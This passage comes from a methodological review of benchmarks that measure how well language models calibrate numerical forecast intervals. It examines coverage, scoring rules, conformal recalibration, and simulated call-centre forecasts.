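Model B gets the better ordinary score because the first question hardly affects it. The log score penalises missing the small number by a factor of two more than missing the large one by a factor of 1.1, so model A does better on it.

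None of the real models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, and DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5%. The log scores gave a somewhat different order. GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4 (74.6% against 75.3%) but a clearly better log score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fairly wide ranges but still missed 32% of outcomes.

GPT-5.4's average log score was 7.32, which is poor. If the top of its typical range was twice the bottom, the width would contribute only 0.69, and its misses would have to be off by a factor of nearly four on average. A few unit errors could explain much of this. Answering in millions instead of single units adds 20 × ln(1,000,000) = 276 points to a question's score, so one such error in 1,000 questions raises the average by 0.28.

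Several models also scored worse when the outcome was between 0 and 1. *QuantSightBench* suggests that fractions require a different kind of reasoning, but the log scale may be responsible. Suppose a model forecasts monthly inflation of 0.3% to 0.5% and the outcome is 0.1%. The forecast is only 0.2 percentage points too high, but it gets the same log score, 22.5, as a forecast of 300 to 500 deaths when 100 people died. The benchmark's formula also omits the constant that epidemic forecasters add, so a range that starts at zero is infinitely wide.

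Coverage also fell as the numbers grew. Most models had coverage above 80% for outcomes between 1 and 10, but most had coverage below 65% for outcomes over 100,000. The questions are grouped by outcome, so an unexpectedly high outcome is more likely both to land in a higher group and to fall outside the predicted interval. That effect is probably small here, because the outcomes differ by many orders of magnitude across questions.

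A cleaner comparison groups the questions by how many rounds of searching and reasoning the model used, a number that doesn't depend on the outcome. Coverage fell from about 86% after one round to 65% after five. Models seem to search more when a question is hard, but they don't widen their ranges enough to make up for the difficulty.

The prompt's wording also affected results. When it didn't mention a level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell to 68.2% and its score worsened to 11.44. More reasoning had mixed effects. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort in a version of the test without search, while GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. Hobor and colleagues found that more effort widened the ranges without significantly improving coverage.

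### Too narrow or in the wrong place?

Counting misses below and above the models' intervals separately would help to show whether the intervals were too narrow or in the wrong place. None of the five studies reports such counts, but two give other evidence.

Hobor and colleagues found that the models' estimates were clearly too low in one of their four datasets, a US health survey. The median estimate was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. The models did well on rare conditions and badly on common ones, so many of their ranges must have been too low as well as too narrow.

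Leban and colleagues examined the question more systematically, using invented datasets whose true causal effects they knew. Each dataset comes with a story that describes how its variables affect one another. In the interval tasks, the model reads the story, writes code to analyse a table of data, and estimates an effect with a 95% interval. If the data can't determine the effect, the correct answer is to say so. In one story, farmers receive a subsidy for irrigation, but the data can't determine how much irrigation increases soil erosion, because an unrecorded property of the soil affects both. In the harder versions, the table gives noisy measurements of some variables and their exact values in only a small share of the rows.

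Twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, produced 2,231 usable intervals. Coverage was 79% when the data were clean and 29% when the measurements were worst. Leban and colleagues classed 72% of all misses as centred but too narrow, and 27% as having a misplaced estimate. A typical interval in the first group would have had to be 2.7 times as wide to contain the true effect. With clean data, all 15 misses were centred but too narrow. With the worst measurements, 39% of misses had a misplaced estimate.

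The 72% probably overstates how many intervals were in the right place. Leban and colleagues count an estimate as centred if its relative error is at most 0.25. In one example, the true effect was −0.121, and Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017, with an interval of roughly [−0.048, 0.013]. The estimate misses 86% of the effect, but they report a relative error of about 0.09. The figures match if they divided the error by one plus the size of the effect instead of by the effect itself. By that standard, any estimate from −0.40 to 0.16 would have counted as centred, including some with the wrong sign.

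The eight leading models all missed on that task in every attempt, because noise in the measurements made a real relationship look almost flat. Nearly all used standard formulas or the bootstrap, which may explain why their intervals were so narrow. These methods allow for the chance selection of rows in the table but, unless the analyst adapts them, not for errors in reconstructing the hidden variables, which grow as the measurements get worse. Models whose intervals contained the true effect used much the same methods but reported wider intervals on the noisier data.

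Estimates could also vary widely between attempts. On one task with a true effect of 0.42, Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, then 0.20, then 0.82. Its interval scores were 0.18, 5.0 and 9.9, so one attempt per task can give a misleading picture of a model.

Interval quality also changed the overall ranking. On the harder of the two exams, GPT-6 Astra passed 90% of the yes-or-no and similar tasks, the most of any model, while the open-weight model GLM 5.3 passed 73%. But GLM 5.3 came first overall and Astra fourth, mainly because of Astra's intervals.

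The exam's version of the interval score is not strictly proper. Leban and colleagues divide each score by one plus the size of the true effect and cap the result at 10, so that one terrible miss can't dominate the average. Like the cap in the WCIS, this cap could reward a model for gambling on a narrower interval when its honest one is extremely wide. But typical intervals had scaled widths of about 0.1 or less, so the cap probably had little effect on the best strategy.

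### What recalibration repairs

Two of the studies widened the models' ranges with conformal prediction, using questions with known answers to calculate how much to widen them. Coverage then came close to the nominal level in both studies, but the two corrections work differently.

Epstein and colleagues add the same number of powers of ten to both ends of every range. This improved the score at every level. At 99%, the average over the three models fell by 59%. (The abstract gives 54%, which matches GPT-4o mini alone.)

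The corrected ranges were probably very wide. When coverage equals the nominal level, the expected penalty is (2/α) × α × d = 2d, where d is the average distance of a miss. GPT-4o mini's corrected score at the 99% level was 109, so its average width plus twice its average miss was about 109 powers of ten. If the remaining misses averaged no more than 40 powers of ten, the average range spanned about 30 or more. Such ranges can have the right coverage, but they are too wide to guide a decision. If the calibration set had 500 questions, the fifth-worst miss would determine the size of the correction for every question, including the easy ones.

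Hobor and colleagues instead multiply each range's width by a common factor and centre the result on the model's estimate. This keeps the differences between confident and unconfident answers. But with about 30 calibration questions per dataset, the 95% level requires the largest factor in the calibration set, so a single bad answer can determine the correction.

Neither method corrects a bias in the estimates. Suppose a model estimates that 18% of people have a condition, with a range of 15% to 21%, and the true share is 40.3%. To reach the true share, the range has to extend 22.3 points from the estimate in both directions, from below zero to 40.3%. Half of the added width is on the wrong side. If the estimates are usually too low, moving them up first would give the same coverage with narrower ranges.

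### From simulated call centres to real changes

At the end of October 2026, Siddiqui and Perera tested models including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. The tests used simulated call centres at 14 fictional banks, based on real call records. The models read 26 weeks of management reports, then forecast how each of several changes would affect outcomes such as waiting times and staff costs. Each forecast included an 80% interval.

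On average, every model got the direction of each effect right, but all of them overstated the size of the same three effects.

| Change | Effect | Models' average forecasts | Simulated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistance for staff | Shorter calls | 9.0 to 12.6 seconds | 8.6 seconds |
| Callbacks instead of holding | Shorter waits | 1.1 to 5.4 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| AI voice agent | More repeat contacts | 0.46 to 0.58 percentage points | 0.10 percentage points |

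Siddiqui and Perera suspect that the models relied too much on exaggerated sales material in the test, but they haven't checked this by removing the material. Such reliance would explain the first two errors better than the third, since a seller has no reason to exaggerate a drawback.

Despite these errors, the leading models' intervals contained 80% to 100% of the simulated effects. GPT-6 Astra had the best forecasts, but in Leban and colleagues' tests only 46% of its 95% intervals contained the true effect, so overconfidence depends on the task as well as the model. The weekly reports may have helped by showing how much the outcomes normally vary.

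The headline score is the percentage improvement in the interval score over a baseline that always forecasts zero effect with a zero-width interval. The nine ranked models improved on it by 53% to 77%. But this baseline is easy to beat because it allows for no uncertainty. Its score of 10.19 implies that effects averaged about one standard deviation in size, since at the 80% level each standard deviation of a miss adds 10 to the score. If the effects were normally distributed around zero, a forecaster who knew only their typical size could improve on the baseline by about 56% by giving the same interval every time. The lowest-ranked models may therefore have contributed little beyond a sensible interval width.

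To test whether the results carry over to real organisations, Siddiqui and Perera gave 12 models disguised descriptions of 33 real changes, such as software teams adopting AI coding tools. This time they used a better baseline, with an interval based on how much the outcomes varied before the change. The models' ranking in the simulation closely matched their ranking on the real changes, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The simulation ranking correctly predicted which of two models would do better on the real changes in 89% of pairs, compared with 67% for a ranking by price.

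That agreement is somewhat uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.50 to 0.92, and the correlation falls to 0.73 when the two changes at a US bank are left out. The evidence that the models differed on the real changes was also weak (p = 0.07).

It is also unclear which skill carries over from the simulation to the real changes. The models' coverage in the two settings had a rank correlation of 0.78. A model that usually gives intervals of about the right width will score well in both, even if its estimates are no better than other models'. Siddiqui and Perera acknowledge that a high rank may reflect good judgement of uncertainty as much as accurate estimates. One could separate the two by comparing the errors of the models' point estimates, or by recalibrating every model's intervals before scoring them.

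### Do the benchmarks measure ordering?

The 0.92 describes only how the models rank against each other. Neither the four benchmarks nor Hobor and colleagues report how well a model's intervals rank cases.

Leban and colleagues come closest to measuring order. They compute the AUC for tasks that ask for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, but their overall ranking uses the Brier score for those tasks, and they don't measure order for intervals.

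In *QuantSightBench*, wider ranges tend to go with larger errors, which bears on whether width ranks forecasts by reliability. But the benchmark divides both width and error by the actual outcome, which can create this pattern by itself. Suppose a model gives the range [80, 120] for every question. If the outcome is 100, the relative width is 0.4 and the relative error is 0. If the outcome is 20, they are 2 and 4. Relative width and error rise together even though the model never changed its range. Dividing by the model's own central estimate would avoid this.

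For some of these benchmarks, the order of the outcomes would mean little because the quantities are so different. Almost any model would correctly rank the silver shortfall in ounces above the number of deaths in a plane crash.

The order of the effects matters to a manager who can make only one of several changes. Siddiqui and Perera could use their existing forecasts to check whether each model correctly predicts which changes at a given bank would shorten waits the most. Overstating every effect fivefold would leave the ranking intact, but smaller, uneven errors could change it.

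The planning results suggest that interval scores are an incomplete guide to such choices. Each model also chose a plan for each bank, valued by the share of total costs it saved. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 had similar forecast scores, with improvements of 59% and 62%. But Luna's plans saved only 0.7% on average, while Haiku was among seven models whose plans saved 5% to 7%. The comparison doesn't test ordering alone, because a plan can combine many changes and Luna's often cost more than they saved.
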